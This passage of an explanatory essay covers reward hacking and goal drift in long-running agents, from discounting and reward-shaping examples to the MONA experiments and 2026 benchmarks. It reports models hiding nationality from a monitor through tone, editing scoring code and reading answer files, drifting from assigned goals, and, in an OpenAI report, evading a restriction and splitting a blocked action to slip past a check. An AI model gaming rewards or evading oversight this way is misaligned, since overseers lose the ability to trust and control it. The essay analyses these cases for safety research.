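This is 1.44 at γ = 0.9, so the agent should finish. Raising γ to 0.99 leaves the rewards unchanged but gives later ones more weight. The result is then 19.4, so the agent should circle. The two plans are equally good when γ^5 = 10/11, which makes γ about 0.981 and the effective horizon about 36 steps.

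The agent could also circle for a while and then finish.

| Laps before finishing | Reward at γ = 0.9 | Reward at γ = 0.99 | Value to designers who don't mind waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.50 | 10.46 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 13.71 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.44 | 19.34 | 10 |
| Never finishes | 1.44 | 19.40 | 0 |

At γ = 0.99, each extra lap raises the agent's reward, and the totals approach 19.4, which is what circling forever earns. So the reward has no drop at infinity, and the endless path is the agent's best plan. The loss falls on the designers. If they don't mind how long they wait, the outcome is worth 10 to them however many laps the agent makes before finishing, and 0 if it never finishes. They are then in much the same position as the drinker, since no single lap ruins the task. But the drinker, unlike the agent, ends up worse off by her own utility function.

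Fixed-length tests can hide the problem. Suppose the agent doesn't discount and knows that the episode will end after 51 steps. It will circle ten times and finish on the last step, for a total of 20. In a longer episode it will finish later, much as Hutter's agent keeps working longer before its holiday. The designers would see an agent that always finishes and might not guess that it would circle forever if the episode had no end.

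### Damage that the reward leaves out

In the other kind of case, the agent's best plan doesn't depend on the horizon, but its work becomes harmful as it continues. Suppose an agent maintains a computer program, making one change at each step and earning a reward of 1. Each change also leaves an unmeasured fault that lowers the true value of that step and every later step by 0.02. By step k there are k faults, so the true value of the step is 1 − 0.02k. The true total after n steps is n − 0.01n(n + 1).

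| Steps | Measured reward | True value at the latest step | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 8.9 |
| 49 | 49 | 0.02 | 24.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 24.5 |
| 99 | 99 | −0.98 | 0 |
| 150 | 150 | −2 | −76.5 |
| 200 | 200 | −3 | −202 |

The true total peaks around step 50, returns to zero at step 99 and keeps falling, while the measured reward rises by 1 at every step. An agent that pursues the measured reward will continue at any discount factor.

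This case has no discontinuity at infinity either. Without discounting, the true total falls steadily and passes any given level of harm after a finite number of steps. With discounting, the true value of continuing forever is 1/(1 − γ) − 0.02/(1 − γ)², which is 8 at γ = 0.9, 0 at γ = 0.98 and −100 at γ = 0.99. The damage grows by a fixed amount at each step, but its weight shrinks by a fixed factor, so what happens after step t matters less as t increases.

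The harm also comes from particular steps, mostly the earlier ones, although the later ones look worse in the table. In a run of 200 steps, the first change earns 1, but its fault costs 0.02 on every step, or 4 in total, for a net loss of 3. The last change also earns 1, but its fault costs 0.02 only once, so it is beneficial. Each of the first 150 changes does more harm than good. A reviewer who looked for the cause only at step 200, where the program performs worst, would miss these changes.

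This agent and the drinker both pass a review that considers one step at a time, if the reviewer uses the measured reward. But a reviewer who knew all the harm each fault causes could tell the agent which changes to skip, and a test of a hundred steps would reveal the harm. Neither method would work for the drinker, because each drink really helps her and any finite number of drinks is harmless.

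### The bicycle and the boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent rewarded only at the goal may wander for a long time before finding it, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm found that when they rewarded progress towards the goal, the agent could learn to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly.

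The agent rode the bicycle in circles because its reward had no penalty for riding away from the goal. Suppose a loop brings the bicycle ten metres closer to the goal and then takes it ten metres away again. If each metre of progress adds 1 to the total reward and moving away subtracts nothing, every lap adds 10, although the bicycle ends up where it began.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the score comes from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and didn't finish the course, yet it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

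DeepMind (2020) treats the boat as another case of shaping that changed the best plan. But the bicycle task had its own goal, and the progress rewards were added to it, whereas the score in CoastRunners doesn't directly reward progress around the course. So the boat's designers would also have needed a reward for what they wanted.

### How to reward progress without rewarding circles

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward and showed how to avoid them. The designer first gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher the closer the agent is to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

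F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If γ = 1, the agent gains reward when the potential rises and loses the same amount when it falls back. On the bicycle's loop, the agent gains 10 on the way in and loses 10 on the way out.

The general proof adds up the extra rewards for a run through the states s_0, s_1, ..., s_T. The reward for the step from s_t has weight γ^t, so the sum is

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + ... = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

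Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. In an endless run, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits. If the run ends, the designer can set the final state's potential to zero. Either way, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s_0) whatever the agent does, so they can't change which plan is best.

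When γ is below 1, a loop can still earn a positive reward, but no more than standing still for the same number of steps. Suppose the bicycle is ten metres from the goal, its potential is −10, and γ = 0.99. A five-step loop and five steps of standing still each earn (1 − 0.99^5) × 10 = 0.49. Riding to the goal, circling forever and standing still forever all earn 10 in total, so the agent has no reason to circle. If the designers in the circling example replaced the reward for laps with one of this kind, finishing would be the best plan at every γ.

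Ng and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the problem, no other kind of added reward is safe. (Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number is also harmless.) For example, if each trip around a loop gives the agent a net gain in added reward, circling will beat finishing in some task with a small enough reward and a discount factor close enough to 1.

This kind of shaping only protects the designers' original reward. The agent with the faulty program would behave the same way after shaping, because the original reward already ranks longer runs above shorter ones. To fix that reward, the designers would have to include the harm from the faults, which they can do only if they know about the faults.

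### Plans that pay off only later

A longer horizon also lets an agent learn to take an action that doesn't benefit it now because it will lead to reward later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies this in reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. A single-step hack earns a high reward through one undesired action, while a multi-step hack needs at least two steps to earn the high return.

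One of the paper's three experiments takes place on a small grid with two boxes. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes into the hole. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, but the second box makes up for as many as 100 extra steps. Agents with a short optimization horizon didn't learn to block the camera, and agents with a longer one did. As in the circling problem, a longer horizon changed the best plan.

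The other two experiments used a language model and lasted only two steps. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. The result was similar in all ten training runs.

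In the other, the model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide whether to accept it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to convey it through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched the nationalities, the model's decisions changed.

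Farquhar and colleagues propose a remedy called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions for their immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow. MONA sets the discount factor γ to 0, so later rewards don't count, and adds an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the future. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only if the overseer can see the point of the preparation. In the circling example, the agent would finish, because an overseer would have no reason to approve another lap.

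The method prevented the multi-step hacks in all three experiments. In the loan experiment, it reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. But the hack returned when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on results. They had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and rewarded the summary according to the outcome, and the model learned to pass the nationality to the copy. The overseer therefore has to judge an action by whether it seems good in advance rather than by its results.

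This makes the agent less capable in some ways. It won't learn excellent plans that no overseer would have approved, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for early-2025 systems and present it as preparation for far more capable ones.

Unlike the drinker's path, the hacks in these experiments are not a series of improvements. Blocking the camera leaves the agent worse off unless it then uses the second box. The simple tests come closer to a series of acceptable steps, because each test is valid but together they cover too little. MONA would not stop an agent if the overseer approved each step without noticing the damage, so the agent with the faulty program would still receive approval for every change.

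### Do longer tasks lead to more reward hacking?

Several studies from 2026 suggest that the rewards of long-running AI agents do have this flaw, though not necessarily because small harms accumulate. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 30 programming tasks, from a data reader of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the instructions required. The paper measures reward hacking by the difference between the two pass rates.

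Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile, it rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. The fit was loose, with an R² of 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. Giving the agents more attempts to improve their code didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse.

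The tests are somewhat like judging drinks one at a time, because features that pass separately can fail together. But the gap doesn't show that an agent cheated, since an agent that honestly tried to connect the parts of a large program and failed would produce the same result. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps for weaker models, which fits this explanation as well as theirs. Some cases were clearly cheating, such as a "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. They didn't examine whether the failures built up over many reasonable changes or came from one bad design decision.

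In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) looks for specific acts, such as reading an answer file, changing the scoring code or inventing the output of a skipped step. Across 13 models, the share of runs with at least one such act ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven, with five chains of each length per model. Rates tended to be higher in longer chains. They averaged 8.1% in chains of five tasks and 2.3% in chains of five much smaller tasks.

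Longer chains may have a higher rate of cheating only because they give the agent more opportunities to cheat, even if their length doesn't change its behaviour. An agent with a constant 2% chance of cheating on each task will cheat at least once in about 10% of five-task chains and 13% of seven-task chains. Thaman counts a run if it contains even one forbidden act, so the results mostly concern single bad steps. Changes to the environment, such as removing access to the answer file, reduced the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without making the agents less successful at the tasks.

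Training seems to greatly affect how often a model cheats. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples after its initial training, cheated in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base but learned by reinforcement, cheated in 13.9%. Thaman cautions that reinforcement learning may not be the only cause, because the two models differ in all of their later training.

A long run can also give an agent time to complete a single elaborate hack. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) examined software tasks that take agents hours, and found that several attempts to cheat took 30 to 40 steps or more. Fifteen of the 20 tasks it audited had at least one attempt, though none earned a reward. The attempts used between 5% and 45% as much text as honest work on the same task, so a successful cheat would often have earned the reward with less work.

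*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) comes closer to the models of addiction. It gave each AI model 20 long runs of text-based games in which it could remember earlier games. The AI models often needed several wins and losses before they found a hack, but once one had hacked a game, it almost certainly did so again. The paper calls hacking "addictive". The first hack may have made the next one more likely, or the AI models that hacked once may already have been the most inclined to hack. Testing which explanation is right would require giving the same AI model a history with a hack and a history without one, then comparing what it did next.

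### Goal drift

Researchers have run roughly this kind of experiment to study goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal it received at the start. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, told four language models from 2024 to manage a simulated share portfolio and either maximize profits or minimize the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The models then received news and emails encouraging the opposite goal. The researchers ran each test with 20 random variations and scored drift from 0 to 1.

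When the instructions simply stated the goal, all four models drifted, with drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the models to ignore everything else greatly reduced the scores, but it worked less well when they had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the temporary phase, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens.

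The models failed to sell shares they should no longer have held more often than they failed to buy the right new ones. Keeping such a share for another quarter may well do little harm, but never selling it defeats the goal. Buying the wrong share, by contrast, goes against the instructions each time. Arike and colleagues scored the failure to sell by what the agent held at the end of the run, so it isn't clear from their results whether the harm built up gradually.

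The researchers also looked for a cause of the drift. Filling the temporary phase with a long meaningless message produced much less drift, so distance from the original instructions explains little. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies with nonsense, drift afterwards increased with the number of these replies. This suggests the models tend to repeat whatever they appear to have done before. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

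*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, mostly from 2025. Except for GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, the models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when they took over the portfolio and decision record of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, many adopted its drift. Some recognized the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all the share-trading tests.

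*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that three models writing software broke their instructions more often as a run went on, particularly when messages in the environment argued against those instructions. The models were more likely to abandon a rule that conflicted with security or privacy than one that protected them. The programs were small and the choices somewhat artificial, but the results suggest that checking an agent only at the start of a run can miss later violations.

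In these cases, earlier steps change later ones, whereas the daily drinker's choices don't influence one another. A drifting agent is closer to the person with a habit, because a small departure today may do most of its harm by making tomorrow's departure more likely. *Inherited Goal Drift* supports this most directly, since the same models behaved well when given a clean history and often badly when given a drifted one. But the departures in those drifted histories already violated the goal, so the paper doesn't show that acceptable steps can add up to a harmful result.

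### One bad step or many acceptable ones?

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) makes that claim about a model in actual use. OpenAI built the model to work alone for very long periods and gave some of its staff access, then paused access after seeing unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had missed.

In one incident, a model had instructions to share a result only inside the company, but it worked for an hour to find a way around a restriction and published the result outside. Earlier models had given up at the same point. The long run mattered here because it gave the model time to keep trying, and the violation was a single act rather than an accumulation of small harms.

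In another incident, an automated check blocked the model from using information it wasn't supposed to have. The model split the blocked action into parts that the check didn't detect. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The steps did pass the automated check, but a careful human reader would probably have objected much sooner, because the model wrote in its comments that it was avoiding the check. The steps were acceptable only if their purpose was ignored. The agent with the faulty program passes its reviews for a similar reason.

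OpenAI responded by building tests from the incidents and adding a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. It had also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them, which kept it within its instructions for longer. When OpenAI replayed earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and, by the time of the report, had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks. The report gives no rates, and a replayed model doesn't always attempt the same thing, so it is hard to tell how much the monitor helped.

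A monitor that reviews whole runs would catch the circling agent if it could recognize that the agent was never finishing the task. It would help with hidden damage only if it could detect the faults. To help with the daily drinker, it would have to predict whether she would ever stop.

None of these studies separates harm that builds up over individually acceptable steps from harm caused by one bad step. *HINTBench* (2026) comes closest. An auditor reviews completed runs in which nobody attacked the agent or gave it harmful instructions, decides whether each run was unsafe, and marks one or more risky steps in the unsafe runs. Because this method attributes the danger to particular steps, it is poorly suited to runs in which every step would be judged acceptable and only the total is harmful.

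Researchers could test for the difference by replaying a harmful run with one step replaced by a harmless one and the others held fixed. If a single replacement prevents the harm, the run contained a decisive bad step. In the 200-step example, no single replacement would prevent it, because even skipping the first change would only raise the true total from −202 to −199. Stopping the run at step 50 would raise it to 24.5. The test would be harder to carry out on a language model, because changing one action may change the later ones.
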